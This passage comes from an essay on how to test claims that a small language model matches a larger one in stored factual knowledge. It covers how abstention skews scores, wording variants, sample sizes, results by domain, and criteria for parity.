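Even the highest possible score for gpt-oss-20b is lower than the actual score of gpt-oss-120b, so refusals can't explain the gap. The same is true of Gemma 4 31B and all three larger models it was paired with.

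GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are harder to compare. GPT-4o mini ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena in 2024, before the correction for style, and scored 10 points below GPT-4o on Li's test. But GPT-4o declined to answer far more often, and the two ranges overlap slightly. The models could have equal knowledge only if GPT-4o mini knew almost everything it declined to answer and GPT-4o knew almost nothing it declined to answer, which is very unlikely. The real gap is probably wider than 10 points. On SimpleQA, where both models attempted 99 percent of the questions, it was about 30 points.

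If the tester reports only a score that rewards abstention, it can wrongly suggest that a small model knows as much as a much larger one. Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 E4B, which has 8 billion parameters, an AA-Omniscience index of −20, compared with −45 for Gemma 4 31B and −21 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. Google could truthfully have said that Gemma 4 E4B matched DeepSeek V3.2 on a test of knowledge. But DeepSeek V3.2 answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly and must have got about 54 percent wrong, and a model that declines more often can reach the same index with far fewer right answers.

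Each fact should appear in several wordings, including a reversed one because of the reversal curse. The tester should decide in advance how many wordings a model has to get right, for example three out of four. The tester can also count the facts that each model gets right in at least one wording. If the small model matches the large one on that count but scores lower on the stricter one, it may have stored as many facts but be worse at recalling them.

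Several wordings of one fact don't count as separate questions in the sample size formula, because a model that lacks the fact will usually fail them all. The test still needs about 1,900 facts. With four wordings, two thinking budgets and two sets of instructions about guessing, each model has to give 30,400 short answers.

### Results by domain

A small model may equal a large one overall because it is better in one field and worse in another. Jackson and colleagues found such differences even among leading models. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A law firm that chose a small model for its overall score could get one that knows much about programming languages but little about case law.

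Domain results take many more questions. AA-Omniscience averages 1,000 questions in each of its six domains, enough for a margin of about 4 points. The 600 published questions include only about 100 per domain, which raises the smallest margin to 13 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using them for domain results.

A developer who claims equality in all six domains has to pass a test in each one. If two equal models have an 80 percent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, they will pass all six only 26 percent of the time ($0.8^6$). To raise that to 80 percent with a 3-point margin, the developer needs about 3,100 questions per domain, or 18,600 in total.

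### What would count as parity

The claim of equal knowledge holds for the facts tested if, when both models must answer every question without search, the interval for the gap between them lies within the margin at both thinking budgets. The interval must lie within the margin for the moderately obscure facts as well as on average, since almost any two models are equal on the best-known facts. The claim is false for the facts tested if the interval lies entirely beyond the margin in the large model's favour, even at the thinking budget that suits the small model best.

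Many results will support a narrower claim. If the models are equal only on the first two tiers, the developer can say that the small model knows as many common facts as the large one, which may be all that most users need. If they are equal only with search, the developer can recommend the small model as a research assistant but can't say that it has stored as much knowledge.

Two models that pass the test may still know different facts. Suppose each gets half the questions right, and on 40 percent of the questions only one of them is right. Then the large model alone is right on 20 percent of the questions, and the small model alone is right on another 20 percent. A user who replaced the large model with the small one would lose two fifths of the facts the large one could recall and gain the same number of others.
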